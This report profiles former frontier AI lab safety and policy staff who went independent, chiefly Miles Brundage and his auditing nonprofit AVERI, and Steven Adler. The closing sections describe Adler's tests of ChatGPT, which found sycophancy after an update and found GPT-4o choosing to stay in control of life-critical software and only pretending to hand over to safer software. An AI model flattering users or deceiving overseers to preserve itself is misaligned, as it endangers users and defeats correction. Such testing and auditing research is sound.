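# Independent research careers of former frontier AI lab safety and policy staff

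## What it means to work independently after leaving an AI lab

Frontier labs are companies that train the most capable general AI models, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All three employ people to find out what harm the models could do, make the models behave as intended and advise on policy. Many who leave these jobs go to another lab, a university, a nonprofit or a government. Others first work independently for a few months or several years. They write, advise and do research, and live on savings, company shares, grants or readers' subscriptions.

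An independent researcher here is someone who sets their own research agenda and works for neither an AI company nor an established organisation. They may hold a grant or a fellowship that pays no salary. Their financial circumstances can differ widely. One may own enough company shares to cover ten years' rent, while another relies on a grant that ends in June. Much of the difference depends on what their lab gave them and how much of it they could keep when they left.

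### What safety staff do, and what they give up

Before a release, some safety staff test whether the model could help someone do dangerous things, such as break into computer systems or make a biological weapon. They often get the model weeks before the public does, sometimes in a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, because refusals would hide what it can do. The company publishes the results in a safety report with the model, and the results can also determine what it does next. When a resignation put its safety record in the news in 2026, Anthropic pointed to its tests for cybersecurity and biology and to its responsible scaling policy, which sets out when the company should slow development or strengthen safeguards (City AM, *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*).

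Alignment researchers work on the models themselves, looking for ways to make them act in accordance with human values. Policy researchers study what rules governments and the company should adopt. Policy research needs less computing power, but it benefits greatly from knowing what the company is about to build.

All of them lose their pay when they leave. Transformer's essay *The perils of AI safety's insularity* gives a sense of the drop: the average stipend of a computer science doctoral student is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. Labs also usually pay partly in equity, or company shares, which employees own only once it vests after a set time at the company. Anyone who leaves earlier forfeits whatever has not vested.

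Researchers who leave a lab also lose computing power. According to Transformer, training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. No individual can match that, but most safety research never required it. Former testers and alignment researchers are more likely to miss access to unreleased models. Outsiders can pay to use released models, but they cannot examine the inner workings of closed ones. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that work without such access can feel less relevant to the people doing it. According to the same article, access also varies within the companies, and some employees report having little more than academics do, so they would lose less by leaving.

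The value of colleagues and inside information is harder to measure. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier are like three years elsewhere. He was complaining about slow scientific conferences, but inside knowledge goes out of date just as quickly, and someone who resigns from a lab in spring has an outdated picture of it by autumn. Friendships last longer. According to Transformer, almost every safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area has close friends inside a frontier lab, and people in the field prefer to work with those they already know. This helps former lab staff, who are seldom strangers to potential collaborators. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, said that when he was choosing members for a new team, he had the extra job of vetting applicants he didn't know.

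Despite these losses, leaving has one large benefit. Frontier labs run publication review, a check of what staff may publish, and former staff no longer face it, at least for new research that uses no confidential material. A former OpenAI employee, who asked Transformer for anonymity, remembered an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through papers and blog posts, mostly to judge how they would look. The employee thought the larger effect was that people did not start projects they expected the reviewers to block. This is anonymous testimony about a single company from someone who had already left.

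### Four lines of independence

Leaving a lab changes a person's position in four respects, and they need not change together.

- Employer: whether a company or institution can dismiss the researcher or hold back what they write.
- Agenda: who picks the questions, and who can drop a project halfway.
- Money: whether somebody else's decision could end the researcher's income, and whether the researcher still owns part of a company that they write about.
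- Access: whether the work needs models, computing power or information that only a lab can supply.

Lena, an invented researcher, spent three years testing models for biological dangers and then resigned. She now has no employer and sets her own agenda, studying whether dangers that labs rule out in their safety reports turn up after release. But she lives on a one-year grant from a single foundation, and her tests need a version of the model that does not refuse requests, which only the developer can provide and may withdraw. She will have to look for a job if the foundation doesn't renew her grant, and the project will stop if the developer closes her account. Even if nobody threatens her, she may well choose a next question that would annoy neither of them, which would make her agenda less free than it looked.

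A former lab researcher could work without anyone's permission if her project relied on published safety reports. She could also fund her work with shares from her old job instead of a grant, although those shares would tie her finances to the company whose claims she is checking.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, worked for about seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving. He says he had a mandate to work out what he thought about AI, and that his employer also supported the writing he did mostly in his own time. He was thanking his employer, so he presumably left out any friction. Still, he seems to have had more freedom to set his agenda on a salary than Lena may have on her grant.

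Independent researchers are defined by their employer and agenda. They differ most in their funding and access, which are not part of the definition. Grants and fellowships are the usual ways to get both. A grant is money a funder gives for a stated piece of work, normally for a fixed period and without hiring the recipient. A fellowship attaches a person to an institution for a time. Some fellowships include a stipend, while others provide only a title and colleagues.

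AI safety has few large funders. According to Transformer, Coefficient Giving alone has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into work on what it calls "navigating transformative AI", and individual researchers are among the recipients. (Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.) Donors with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity to where it does the most good, dominate AI safety funding. A researcher who leaves a lab for a grant can therefore end up depending on a funder instead of an employer, and that funder may also support the nonprofits where the researcher's friends work.

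### Who belongs to the group

People rarely stay independent in this sense for good. Someone who founds an organisation counts as independent only until it exists, because afterwards they have a payroll, a board and donors to satisfy. Daniel Kokotajlo worked in OpenAI's governance division from 2022 to 2024 and now leads the AI Futures Project, so he counts only for the time between the two. Miles Brundage likewise counts from when he left OpenAI in 2024 until he became a founder.

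Unlike researchers who became independent, Jan Leike moved straight from OpenAI to Anthropic in May 2024. He had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems far more capable than people. He left over much the same worries that made others leave the industry, but he kept a salary, computing power and access to unreleased models. Jacob Hilton, who did research at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, left the industry but still works within an institution. He now runs the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit.

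Some safety staff stop working on AI. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned over a conflict of values, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'*. Newton (2026) recalls in *The AI safety vibe shift* that Sharma left in February 2026 to study poetry. His job and arguably his reasons for leaving fit the subject of this report, but studying for a poetry degree is not independent research on AI.

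### Jacob Coxon, a case at the edge

Jacob Coxon is a doubtful member for the opposite reason. He left over safety but had never held a safety job. He joined OpenAI in 2023, worked on GPT-4o among other models, and moved to Anthropic in 2026. At both companies he helped make models more capable by working on pretraining, the stage where a model gains most of its knowledge by learning to predict vast amounts of text. On September 8, 2026, he announced on X that he had resigned. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards an AI that could improve itself beyond human control. Two days later Newton put the post's views at 159 million.

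In an interview with TIME, which The Bhutanese reprinted as *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, Coxon said he had concluded that progress was speeding up and was not under control. No single discovery prompted his decision.

Coxon's financial interests are unusually clear because he discussed them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports him saying that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that the company's equity begins to vest after six, so he gave up all of it by leaving. He said he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". This answers a common suspicion that talk of world-ending AI is a sales pitch for the companies that build it, but only in part, since he still owns equity in OpenAI. A warning that hurt the whole industry would cost him money, which suggests he is sincere, though one that hurt only Anthropic might not.

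He mostly gave interviews in the days after the post. He had offered The Wall Street Journal an exclusive before publishing it, and then talked to Axios, Wired and TIME. According to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*, he told Wired that he admired the scenario *AI 2027* and a similar work, *AI 2040*, and might produce "independent commentary" of that kind. If AI did not run out of control, he might work for an auditing agency or some other outside body that checks on the labs. Only the commentary would make him an independent researcher, and even *AI 2027* came from an organisation with a staff, Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project. An auditing agency would give him an employer again, and perhaps some of the access he had just given up.

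### What the evidence can bear

Coxon's resignation also illustrates how far to trust what departing staff say about themselves, since they write their statements at a moment of strong feeling and often for the public. Fortune (2026) complained that Coxon's statement named no culpable leaders, proposed no legislation and didn't describe in detail how Anthropic does its research. The magazine quoted the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting" and asked for specific instances of negligence that somebody could correct.

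The criticism has force, and Coxon's later comments strengthen it. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. So the post's charge of irresponsibility was a judgement about the race itself, and few of the people behind those 159 million views will have seen that explanation.

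Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about what the staff believe. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, but that it was trying its best. So a current employee with a job to lose confirmed that staff have the fears Coxon described, though he disputed the blame Coxon placed on the company. Few departure statements get even this much checking, and for most of them the only public account of the leaver's motives is their own.

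Case histories draw on a wider range of material, such as essays, interviews and lists of publications, but they over-represent people who publish. Coxon had a Wikipedia article within a day of his post. A tester who resigns, lives on savings during a year of unsuccessful research and then takes a job at a bank leaves little public record. Any collection of known cases therefore makes independent work look more productive than it is, and probably more affordable.

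Documents correct for some of this but have their own gaps. Contracts and equity papers set out a company's powers over a leaver, though the company may not have used those powers. Grant records give a name, a sum and a purpose, but not what else the person lived on. Survey results depend on which researchers chose to answer. A joint letter or court filing shows that its signatories agreed on a text, but not who wrote it or whether it influenced a judge or legislator. Counting where a whole group of leavers ended up avoids the bias towards famous people, but such groups are so small that a few untraceable people would change the proportions.

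Private finances are the largest gap in the public record. Whether a person could afford two years without a salary may explain more about their choice than any principle they cite, and almost nobody publishes the figures. Coxon disclosed which shares he had lost and which he had kept, but Axios gave no value for either. Many of the researchers who had resigned over safety before him came from Google, and Axios wrote only that their stock had "presumably" vested, since they had worked there for years.

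## Miles Brundage, from OpenAI adviser to independent researcher to founder

Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, worked independently for a time, and in 2025 co-founded a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies. His case is the best documented of its kind. Two days before his last day, he published a long essay about why he was leaving. He kept a newsletter afterwards and later named most of his donors.

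Brundage spent more than six years at OpenAI, first as a research scientist, then as head of policy research and finally as senior adviser for AGI readiness. OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Brundage advised the executives and the board on whether the company was ready for such systems. He also studied whether the world was ready to manage them, including by regulating OpenAI. His teams started the programme in which outside experts attack new models to find weaknesses, and led the work on OpenAI's first several system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. OpenAI broke up the AGI Readiness team as he left. According to Quartz, its economists moved under the new chief economist and its other members joined other teams.

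### Why he left

Brundage, in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, gave three reasons and found it hard to say which mattered most.

Brundage lacked the time and freedom to publish at OpenAI. The company had become so prominent, and so many people checked its publications from so many angles, that he could not write about every topic he cared about. He had helped write several versions of its publication policy and thought some limits were reasonable for a company, but he said that "for me the constraints have become too much". His on-the-record account fits what the anonymous former employee told Transformer about OpenAI's reviewers.

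He also wanted to be less biased. He wrote that it is hard to judge a company fairly while working with its people every day, and he was sure that some bias had affected his own analysis. He thought readers were right to be suspicious of policy ideas from people with a financial stake in the industry. He expected to be more persuasive outside the industry, because people tend to dismiss an AI company's warnings about the speed of AI progress as hype. He did not say whether he still owned OpenAI shares, which would have left him with part of the conflict of interest.

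Brundage had done much of what he set out to do at OpenAI. He had told the executives and the board what he thought the company needed to do and where the gaps were, and he believed he could do more about the world's readiness from outside. He thought neither OpenAI, nor any other frontier lab, nor the world was ready for AGI. He added that OpenAI's leaders would probably agree, and that a company can be unready today and still be on track to be ready in time.

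Brundage thought most people who could work at OpenAI should do so, and that safety and security jobs there were particularly valuable. He thought policy research benefits from independence more often than safety and security work does, though he wanted some policy people to stay in industry and some safety researchers to work independently. He didn't explain why, but his other remarks suggest that a policy recommendation carries weight only if readers trust whoever makes it, and that a salary from a company the policy would regulate damages that trust. A safety researcher depends less on reputation and more on access to the model.

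Brundage expected to lose some knowledge of the newest systems by leaving OpenAI. He thought the loss would be modest because the labs' private models were not far ahead of what the public could use. An example from the same essay suggests it could be larger. People inside frontier labs had understood for some time that a model performs better with more computing power while it answers, not only while it trains. Public analysis of what this meant for policy had barely begun, so outsiders were well behind, perhaps by years, on a question central to one of the topics he planned to study.

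### OpenAI's offer

OpenAI offered to support Brundage's next venture with funding, API credits and early access to new models, and assured him that it would not ask to review his work before publication. Brundage said he appreciated this, but he had accepted nothing by the time he left. The support might compromise his independence or the appearance of it. He wanted to decide with his future colleagues, weighing that risk against the research the support would make possible.

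The promise about review removed one danger, but Brundage would still have faced the one that Lena, the invented researcher, faces with her grant. Although OpenAI would no longer have employed him, it would have controlled part of his funding and his access. But early access would have given him a chance very few outsiders get, to study a model before its release, when a warning is most useful.

He eventually settled most of the matter through the rules of his nonprofit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). According to TBPN Digest's summary of an interview with him, *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026), AVERI accepts API credits but no cash from companies that develop frontier models. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage listed offers of credits from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab, and named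 none of these companies as a donor. He did not mention early model access.

Credits are still worth something, though Brundage didn't say how much. Having five possible suppliers makes him less dependent on any one of them, unless he wants to study a particular company's model.

AVERI's rule also does not cover the months before AVERI existed. Neither the departure essay nor the launch post explains what Brundage lived on then. After six years at OpenAI, he may well have owned enough vested equity to live for a long time without a salary, but that is a guess.

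### What he wrote on his own

Brundage always meant his independence to be temporary. He announced that he would start or join a nonprofit, admitted that he had never started one before, and asked for help from possible co-founders and people who knew how to raise funds. He was also open to running a semi-autonomous project inside an existing organisation. In January 2026 he wrote that he had co-founded AVERI "last year", without giving a month, so his independent period lasted between two and fourteen months. He may have written some of the later essays after AVERI was founded.

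He had named six topics he wanted to study:

- the assessment and forecasting of AI progress
- the regulation of frontier AI safety and security
- AI's effects on the economy
- ways to speed up beneficial uses of AI
- compute governance, which means controlling AI through the chips it needs
- "AI grand strategy", or how humanity as a whole should handle the arrival of AGI

Brundage published at least 14 pieces in the eight months after he announced his departure, counting the departure essay. *Time's Up for AI Policy* had appeared by December 22, 2024, and his newsletter archive lists twelve items from the first half of 2025. The table matches each piece to whichever of the six topics best fits its title and subtitle.

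| Date | Piece | Closest topic |
|---|---|---|
| Oct 23, 2024 | *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* | All six |
| By Dec 22, 2024 | *Time's Up for AI Policy* | Forecasting |
| Jan 15, 2025 | *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* | Regulation |
| Jan 25 | *DeepSeek and the Future of AI Competition* (with the newsletter ChinaTalk) | Grand strategy |
| Feb 2 | *The Real Lesson of DeepSeek's R1* | Forecasting |
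| Feb 11 | Reflections on Vice President Vance's speech at the AI Action Summit | Grand strategy |
| Feb 15 | *Some Very Important Things (That I Won't Be Working On This Year)* | None |
| Mar 11 | *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* | Regulation |
| Mar 22 | Dialogue with Dean Ball on private governance | Regulation |
| Apr 23 | *America First Meets Safety First* (with Grace Werner) | Grand strategy |
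| May 18 | *Why We Need to Think Bigger in AI Policy (Literally)* | Regulation |
| Jun 7 | *AI is a Liquid, Not a Solid* | Compute governance, loosely |
| Jun 18 | *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* | Grand strategy |
| Jun 19 | *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence* | Regulation |

Five of the pieces are about regulation, four about grand strategy, two about forecasting and perhaps one about compute. None is mainly about the economy or beneficial uses. Brundage had expected to focus on one or two topics, and in February 2025 he published a list of five important subjects that he was leaving to others that year.

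These are essays, comments and conversations, and he published some of them very quickly. He wrote about Vance's speech from a Paris airport and called it an emergency blog post. OpenAI's reviewers probably wouldn't have cleared such a post in time to matter, so this is decent evidence that he gained the freedom he left for. The audience was small. By late June, the eleven posts in the 2025 archive that appeared on his own newsletter had between 6 and 47 likes each. Likes are a poor measure of policy influence, though, because a dozen of the right readers may be enough.

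He also took on roles that gave him colleagues without making him an employee. IFP's *Miles Brundage*, his profile at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, lists him as a non-resident senior fellow there and an adviser to the research organisations Epoch AI and RAND. He also belongs to an AI governance forum at the Center for a New American Security. MATS's *Miles Brundage (Miles)*, his profile on the site of a training programme for safety researchers, lists most of the same roles. Both profiles date from after he became AVERI's director, so some of these roles may have begun after his independent period. By January 2025 he had also made a bet about AI progress with Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic. Scene Wiki's *Miles Brundage*, an index entry, traces the bet through links posts on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

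### The case he made

In *Time's Up for AI Policy*, Brundage argued that within a few years companies would almost certainly build and deploy AI that exceeds human performance in nearly every cognitive domain. He argued that policy decisions in the next few months would shape how governments controlled it, and pointed to the first acts of the Trump administration and the new Congress, a British AI bill, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Brundage (2024) expected the administration and Congress to prevent the energy shortage that some people thought would slow AI down, and he thought the world was much likelier to run out of time to prepare.

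A few years earlier, Brundage had told effective altruists that forecasting AI was not necessarily the best use of their time, because many policies are good whatever the exact timeline. He had changed his mind by the time he left OpenAI. He had concluded that most policymakers act only when they believe a problem is urgent, so somebody had to show them that this one was.

The weak point in Brundage's argument is the step from "AI is coming soon" to "the next few months are decisive", since the first could be true without the second. The United States passed no federal law in those months, and Brundage was still proposing new rules in 2026, which suggests he did not think it was too late. Europe did have a real deadline. In January 2025 he published comments on the code's second draft, judging that large companies could mostly comply with even its most demanding parts. The code that followed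 calls for developers of the riskiest models to give outside evaluators free access for testing, but a blog post with 10 likes is not enough evidence that he influenced it.

Brundage developed an argument about international competition over several pieces. He took DeepSeek's R1, a strong and cheap Chinese model released in January 2025, as further evidence that superhuman AI will be easier and cheaper to build than most people think, and that nobody will monopolise it. He and Grace Werner then argued that the United States has to balance competition with cooperation because a monopoly on AGI is impossible. In his departure essay, he warned that countries that believe they are in a race to the finish will cut corners on safety, and that the race raises the risk of an attack on Taiwan, where much of the chip supply chain is. But cooperation requires each side to check that the other keeps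 its promises, which usually means exposing secrets. That problem has held up arms control agreements for decades, and Brundage thought it was also the central problem in regulating companies at home.

People who think that one country can gain a decisive lead, or that China would cheat regardless of what inspectors found, will reject Brundage's argument for cooperation early on. Brundage knew that many people considered his position naive, and replied that they had not thought about how often rivals have had to cooperate to manage catastrophic risks. But past cooperation shows only that it can happen. Whether it would work here depends largely on whether anyone can invent a way to verify safety without giving away secrets.

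In his May 2025 essay, *Why We Need to Think Bigger in AI Policy (Literally)*, Brundage argued that inspectors should examine the safety and security practices of the whole company, not only the properties of each AI system. This shift from models to companies became AVERI's main idea, and he was still making the case for it in April 2026, in Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage*. Two of his collaborators from spring 2025 also joined him at AVERI, Werner as a staff member and Dean Ball, Brundage's partner in the March dialogue, as an adviser. Brundage seems to have used the newsletter to develop the institute's ideas and, to some extent, to find its people.

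### AVERI and its money

Brundage launched AVERI publicly on January 15, 2026. On its home page, *Making third-party auditing of frontier AI effective and universal*, AVERI describes itself as a nonprofit that wants third parties to audit the most powerful AI systems, and the companies behind them, for safety and security. AVERI does not intend to become a large auditor. Brundage calls it a think tank, although it plans a few pilot audits with companies to show how the work can be done.

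Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that AVERI said it had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, which would pay for 14 staff and two years of work. That is about $464,000 per person per year, covering all costs, not only salaries. Brundage named six colleagues at launch, so the institute had about half the staff it was raising money for. Kahn's article is the only source for the funding figures, which do not appear in Brundage's launch post or on the institute's home page.

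The donors are easier to check, because Kahn and Brundage give the same eight names:

- Halcyon Futures
- Fathom
- Coefficient Giving
- Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator
- Craig Falls
- Good Forever Foundation
- Sympatico Ventures
- the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that specialises in AI

Brundage added that no donor provides a majority of the money. In that respect, founding an institution may have made him more independent than a grant from a single foundation would have, though he still had to raise $5.5 million.

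Some of the donors have their own interest in auditing. The AI Underwriting Company writes standards for AI systems, and Brundage told Kahn that it sees audits as a way to check whether companies meet them. Good audits can also help an insurer price its policies better. AVERI has therefore replaced one kind of commercial connection with another, though this doesn't make the case for auditing wrong.

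AVERI has also taken gifts from current and former employees of frontier AI companies, provided they were not executives. "These are people who know where the bodies are buried", Brundage told Kahn, adding that they would like to see more accountability. Excluding executives presumably keeps out people who might give on a company's behalf. But lab employees earn their money from the industry, often in shares, so some of its wealth still reaches AVERI. Brundage did not name these donors or say how much they gave. Anonymity may protect current employees from annoyed managers, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how much the gifts matter.

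### The first paper on auditing

AVERI launched together with a long paper, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which calls for independent experts to verify frontier developers' claims about safety and security and to judge their systems and practices against relevant standards. The experts would need deep and secure access to non-public information. "Frontier" covers general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best.

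The paper calls for auditors to cover deliberate misuse such as cyberattacks, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or user data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. The proposal requires them to examine the company as a whole because a model can do harm without going on sale, for example if its developer uses it internally or a thief copies it. Auditors would therefore look at computing hardware and how managers make safety decisions, and would interview staff.

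The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit justifies. Suppose a developer claims that its model will refuse to help with a cyberattack. At level 1, outside testers try to break the refusals but rely heavily on what the company tells them, including about whether customers get the same model. At level 2, they see more confidential material, take less on trust and consider risks across the company. By level 4, they could rule out any important deception, such as the company giving testers a model specially modified to behave more safely. Kahn describes that level as "treaty grade", good enough to support an international agreement. Brundage had been moving toward the idea of such an agreement in his essays on competition with China.

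Brundage and colleagues rate the best current practice at level 1. They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and want the leading companies to reach level 2 soon. They concede that levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, so the audits that would settle the hardest question, whether rival states can trust each other's AI developers, do not exist yet.

The paper also warns that an audit's findings can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models. It recommends automatic monitoring between major reviews, with conclusions that expire when their assumptions no longer hold. Because auditing could become a box-ticking exercise, the paper also proposes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The nonprofit would be modeled on the body that has overseen American financial auditors since the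 Enron scandal.

The paper has 48 authors, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. None lists a frontier lab as an affiliation, and four give theirs as "independent". According to a note on the first page, being an author does not mean endorsing every claim. Some authors work for organisations that could gain if audits became compulsory, among them the AI Underwriting Company and UL Solutions, which tests products for safety. The paper recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships and observe a cooling-off period when they move between industry and auditing.

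By October 2026, California and dozens of countries wanted mandatory AI audits, although lawmakers were still learning about the pitfalls, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Krywko found in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems were changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. It is unclear how much credit AVERI can take for the political interest, because Brundage and others had proposed third-party auditing in a paper years before he left OpenAI, and the European code was under way before AVERI launched.

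### Should he have left more loudly?

When he left OpenAI, Brundage described advising its leaders as essentially his dream job and praised recent additions to the board. *End of an Era*, an article in Obsolete about the resignation, suggests he may have had larger frustrations. OpenAI had just raised $6.6 billion and reportedly had to restructure as a for-profit company to keep it, while Brundage had written in 2019 that its nonprofit status was part of what attracted him. The article also quotes a commenter on X who doubted that an adviser like Brundage could run out of advice, and who reasoned that if he had finished telling the executives what to do, they were probably not listening.

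Obsolete then weighed the drawbacks and possible benefits of leaving quietly. Safety staff who think their company neglects safety can put pressure on it by saying so publicly, and may make regulation more likely, but they will also discourage other safety-minded people from applying. Losing those applicants matters little if the company's leaders can't be persuaded, but could be serious if they can, because few laws constrain frontier AI and much depends on who is present when companies make decisions. Obsolete offered this as a hypothesis about Brundage's thinking, and allowed that he might simply have had few complaints.

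Several of Brundage's remarks support the hypothesis, though he did not discuss his tone directly in the essay. He wrote that culture matters especially at a frontier lab because its staff make most decisions without regulation to guide them, and that OpenAI needed employees who cared about its mission. He planned to keep working with both industry and its critics. In his farewell message, he told colleagues that people overestimate the downsides of raising concerns and that they had an obligation to speak up while remaining "kind and respectful".

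There are also less flattering explanations. He was still an employee when he posted the essay, and OpenAI's offer of support was still open. He thanked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, among others, for comments on earlier versions. None of this shows that he removed anything, and the essay still included his bluntest judgement, that no lab was ready for AGI.

That judgement also limits how much pressure his courtesy can have spared OpenAI. The press treated the resignation as bad news for the company anyway. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, wrote that the resignation and a former researcher's copyright allegations that week both raised serious questions about OpenAI's culture and direction. Brundage had told the board where OpenAI's gaps were, but he did not list them in the essay. He could have done so just as courteously, as far as confidentiality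 allowed, and given journalists and legislators something to check. Coxon's resignation two years later was far louder but also lacked detail, so tone and substance are separate questions.

It is unclear whether a harsher essay would have influenced OpenAI. Jan Leike wrote in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and the company disbanded Brundage's team five months later, but nobody knows what it would have done without Leike's criticism. Politeness may have had practical value for Brundage, because his institute needs companies to agree to pilot audits and OpenAI is among those offering it credits.

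David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit publicly in 2026. He argued in The Atlantic that AI labs should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). Although he and Brundage left OpenAI differently, their remedies may be similar, since nuclear plants have to let inspectors in.

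## Steven Adler and others who left to write for the public

Steven Adler left OpenAI in November 2024, a month after Brundage, and worked independently for about a year and a half. Both men wrote newsletters about AI policy, but Adler also ran his own tests on ChatGPT and published the results. His case therefore gives a better idea of how much research one person can do without a lab's support, using the same models as any other customer.

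### Four jobs at OpenAI

Adler joined OpenAI in December 2020, when it had about 180 people. In The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, a 2025 podcast interview, he divided his time there into four jobs. He first ran product safety, deciding what customers could do with OpenAI's models and how to catch those who broke the rules. OpenAI had no content policy when he arrived, and its filter for harmful text was so inaccurate that he could improve it just by changing the score at which it flagged something. He then led the deployment of GPT-4 up to the first approvals for early customers. He next moved to the governance team, where he and Rosie Campbell led the testing for dangerous capabilities. He finished with research on AI agents and AGI readiness, including personhood credentials, which *Steven Adler*, his profile on the site of the training programme MATS, describes as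 privacy-preserving ways to tell who is real online.

Adler announced his departure from OpenAI in January 2025, two months after leaving. In a post on X, he called the global race toward AGI a "very risky gamble" (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*).

On the podcast, Adler explained how the race had affected decisions he took part in. When another developer allowed some use of AI without a safeguard, OpenAI counted that as a reason to allow it too, since customers could get it elsewhere and a refusal would prevent little harm. If every company reasons like this, they can all end up without the safeguard, even if none of them wanted that. In 2026, Coxon made a similar complaint about the race but gave much less detail. However, Adler's account comes from memory, and he named neither the developer nor the product.

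In April 2025, Adler used his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, to propose a minimum testing period for frontier models and a set of minimum safety practices. Rules like these let a company be careful without falling behind careless competitors. But they have to bind every company that could catch up, including some Chinese companies.

In *The State of AI Safety with Steven Adler* (Frazier and Adler, 2025), Adler says he thinks "race" is the wrong word for the competition between the United States and China. A race has a finish line, he argues, whereas the lead in AI changes hands, and a country with the second-best AI could still attack the other's power grid. Each government therefore needs to contain the other's most dangerous projects, and reaching some level of AI first would not achieve that. Adler wants treaties that set minimum safeguards, ideally ones that each side can verify.

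Kevin Frazier, who teaches AI law at the University of Texas, objected that China might gladly sign the treaty, because it could give up a contest it expected to lose and concentrate on making the rest of the world depend on its open models. Adler replied that this assumes the United States would have won something by pressing ahead, when scientists do not yet know how to safely build AI smarter than people. His reply depends on his view of the danger, so anyone who thinks the safety problem is manageable can still see the treaty as a bad trade. Adler's treaties also face the same verification problem as Brundage's.

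### Had OpenAI fixed the flattery?

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT, and it began to flatter people and agree with them to a harmful degree, which researchers call sycophancy. Fortune (2025) explained that a sycophantic chatbot can reinforce a user's mistaken beliefs about health or money. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Adler, posting as sjadler (2025), wrote that ChatGPT had encouraged grand delusions and self-harm.

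OpenAI published an explanation of what had gone wrong. Before a release, the company runs safety checks, then gives some users the new version in a small trial and compares measures such as how often they click thumbs up. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI admitted that its pre-release checks included no test for sycophancy. The trial was unlikely to reveal it either, since people who enjoy flattery will presumably click thumbs up.

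Adler had led OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as tricking users into accepting insecure code, so he knew what the missing test might have looked like. He wanted to know what it would have shown and whether the repaired ChatGPT would pass, so he published his own tests on May 8, less than two weeks after the update. He called the results "extremely weird" and concluded that "we're a long way from making AI behave".

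Later work by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, shows why such results can be hard to interpret. Its researchers gave GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same content in different forms, varying whether the user asked a question or made a statement, how certain the user sounded, and whether the prompt was in the first or third person. Two AI graders scored the answers against a detailed rubric. All three models showed almost no sycophancy when the user asked a question, so a tester who only asked questions could have missed the sycophancy that appeared when users stated opinions.

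One person can run a test like this with an ordinary account, and Adler ran his while the subject was still in the news. But OpenAI had already withdrawn the flattering version, so outsiders could examine only its replacement. They also couldn't see the training changes or the results of OpenAI's trial. Adler could therefore show how ChatGPT responded to his prompts in early May 2025, but not what had caused the behaviour or how many users had encountered it.

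### Would ChatGPT put a user at risk to stay in service?

In June 2025 Adler asked GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, to role-play as software that people's lives depended on. In one scenario it was ScubaGPT, which looked after divers. In others it helped diabetics avoid blood sugar problems, flew a plane on autopilot or advised on keeping soldiers safe. Adler then let it choose between replacing itself with safer software and only pretending to do so.

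According to iAfrica, GPT-4o held on to control up to 72% of the time. That was the highest rate, and results varied greatly with how Adler framed the scenario. In some versions, the model put the user first. GPT-4o also lacked deliberative alignment, a newer kind of OpenAI safety training, so the result may not apply to models that had it.

Adler himself raised the most obvious objection, that ChatGPT may have recognised the scenario as a test and might choose differently if it took the danger to be real. Audacy's *ChatGPT could self preserve even at the risk of it's user* quotes him as finding that when he showed ChatGPT the ScubaGPT scenario and asked whether it was a test, it said yes roughly 100% of the time. However, asking the question tends to suggest the answer, so this does not prove that the model thought it was being tested while it was choosing. If it did know, it still picked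 the worse option during a test, when one might expect it to behave best.

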